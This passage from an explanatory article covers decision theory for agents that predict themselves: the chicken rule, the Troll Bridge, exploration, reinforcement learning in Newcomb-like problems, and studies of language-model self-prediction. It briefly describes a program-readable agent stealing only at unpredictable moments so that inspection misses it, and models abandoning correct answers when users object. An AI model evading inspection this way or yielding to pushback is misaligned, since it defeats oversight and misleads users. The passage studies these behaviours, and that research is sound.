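Suppose an agent with this rule could find the spurious proof that it would get $0 for taking $10. The agent can also prove that taking $10 would give it $10, and with a few more lines it can combine the two into a proof that it will not take $10. If the search in the first step is long enough to include those lines, the agent finds this proof and takes $10. The proof system has then proved something false about a calculation it can check, so it is inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, there is no spurious proof for the agent to find. The agent can still prove that taking $5 gives $5 and taking $10 gives $10, so it takes the $10.

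If the proof system is consistent, the agent never carries out its threat, because the first step never finds a proof to defy. Similarly, Scriven's passenger has no well-founded forecast if the driver has all the passenger's information. An outsider who assumes the system is consistent can still predict that the agent will take $10.

The chicken rule fails in an example known as the Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays. If the agent's proof system is inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge as the agent crosses, and the agent will lose 10. The agent follows the chicken rule. When that rule does not apply, the agent stays if it can prove that it would lose 10 by crossing, and otherwise it crosses.

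The system is consistent, so crossing is safe. But suppose there were a proof that crossing loses 10 units of utility. The agent would then stay, unless the chicken rule made it cross. The rule makes it cross only if it has proved that it will not cross, in which case the system is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. A proof that crossing loses 10 would therefore make it true that crossing loses 10. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing loses 10, and the agent stays.

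Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar mistake that doesn't involve proofs. An agent is nearly certain that it always takes the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it concludes that going right is bad and keeps going left, even though the right path might be good.

### Exploring when too certain

An agent can avoid some of these errors by trying each action from time to time. In a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, the agent takes any action it considers too unlikely. Suppose it normally goes left, but goes right if it thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that it will. "I will go right" is then another sentence like X, with a threshold of 1 per cent instead of 50. If a logical inductor supplied the probabilities, its forecast would converge to 1 per cent, and the agent would go right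 about once in a hundred trips. It could not tell in advance which trips these would be, so it would learn what happens when it goes right without having to imagine that it is broken.

From these trips, the agent learns only what happens when it does something unexpected. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her program. If she steals only on rare, unpredictable occasions, the interviewer may still hire her, and her experience will suggest that stealing is worthwhile. But if she made stealing a habit, the interviewer would see this in her program and turn her down.

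### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent's reward usually depends only on its actions, but here the reward also depends on its policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses those actions. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car if they know cars of its type are cautious. A test in which the car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days would miss this, because the other drivers would not know which days those were.

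Bell and colleagues studied value-based agents, which estimate the average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable. Otherwise another action would have a higher estimate, and the agent would start taking it more often.

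In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. A value-based agent that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on taking both, which gives it 5 instead of 10. If it stops exploring early enough, it may keep taking one box because it never learns what taking both would yield.

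The driver has the same problem if the passenger knows her probabilities. If the roads are worth 5 and 3 and the maximum bonus is 3, her best policy is to turn left with probability 2/3, but a value-based learner could settle only on 5/6, the same equilibrium that deliberation reaches.

Whether it gets there depends on how it explores. A softmax agent favors the action with the higher estimate more strongly as a number called the temperature falls. With two actions,

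probability of left / probability of right = e^((estimate for left − estimate for right) / temperature)

To turn left five times as often as right, the agent must have an estimate for left that is higher than its estimate for right by about 1.61 times the temperature. This difference approaches zero as the temperature does, so the agent can keep mixing even when the two estimates are almost equal.

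Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and escaping is worth 10. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The agents reliably learned this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it tries another. As ε shrinks, the agent is always close to certain to take one particular action, so it cannot settle on a mixture. In the standard Death in Damascus problem, where each death is worth 0 and each escape 10, it may still go to each city half the time over the long run. These frequencies match the best policy's, but the agent almost always dies because Death knows which city it currently favors.

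The result is different for the driver because her roads are not equally good. Bell and colleagues proved that if the action frequencies of an agent of this kind settle, all the actions it still takes a substantial share of the time must be equally good when taken for certain. Turning left for certain is worth 5 to the driver and turning right only 3, so her frequencies cannot settle on a substantial share of both. She ends up turning left almost every time. An occasional surprise turn to the right earns her nearly 6, but if she starts favoring the right, the passenger expects it, her reward falls to about 3, and she soon goes back to the left.

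| Policy | Probability or frequency of turning left | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 2/3 | 5.67 |
| Softmax, if it settles | 5/6 | 5.5 |
| ε-greedy, in the long run | Nearly 1 | About 5 |

### When learning never settles

If rewards change continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but learning may not reach it. In the Repellor Problem, a three-action example constructed by Bell and colleagues, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. When a softmax agent gets close to this policy, its learning updates make its choices less even on average. Bell and colleagues proved that the agent's policy almost surely never converges as its softmax temperature falls.

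Bell and colleagues suspect that the same happens in a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper becomes the best choice. Once the agent switches to paper, scissors becomes best, and so on. In simulations, the ε-greedy agent kept cycling between its options, and each cycle took longer than the last, as the driver's runs did under fictitious play. Even the share of all rounds so far in which it played rock kept rising and falling. Bell and colleagues have not proved that the cycling continues forever.

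They suggest that an agent could instead learn to predict how much reward a whole policy would bring. The driver would learn the average reward for each probability of turning left, and so find that 2/3 is best. It is less clear how well this would work in larger problems, where policies far outnumber actions.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems whose hypotheses may not include an accurate model of its environment. The agent judges a plan by its lowest average reward across a range of probabilities, much like the cautious buyer in the adversarial offer.

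### Language models that predict themselves

Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would comply with more than one forecast, a predictor can control the agent's choice by deciding which forecast to announce. An accurate predictor cannot do this to an agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears, because any forecast the predictor announced would be wrong. An agent can also choose in advance how it will respond to each forecast, and may be able to ensure that only forecasts that suit it would be accurate.

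Recent experiments have mostly tested the more basic question of whether language models can predict their own behaviour at all. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for the smallest change to a case that would change their own decision about it. In one test involving house prices, telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to consider possible changes and predict its response to each before answering raised the share of answers that would actually have changed its decision only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Its predictions were often wrong.

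Researchers also disagree about whether models have special access to facts about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict them. Critics replied that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test in *Strangers to Themselves* and found little sign of special access. They compared models' predictions with how often the models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. The test covered nine sets of behaviour and used models from six companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with behaviour, and 0 would mean that there was no such relationship.

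| What the model predicted | What it knew | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Its own behaviour | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour | Its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own behaviour | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |

Models predicted themselves no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Another model that saw the same record predicted them better than they predicted themselves (a correlation of 0.28 versus 0.19). The most advanced models in the study showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the results do not rule out a small one.

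Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions about the kinds of behaviour in the records, but it also changed how the models behaved, so a trained model's predictions could describe its behaviour before training instead of after. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Another round of training on new records could change the behaviour again. As with the radio station's forecasts, whether repeated training led to accurate self-predictions would depend on how strongly the behaviour responded to each round.

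In these experiments, models made forecasts about themselves, but the experiments did not test whether a model would comply with a forecast or defy it. One direct test would be to tell one copy of a model that it will choose A, tell another that it will choose B, and compare their choices with those of a copy that receives no forecast.
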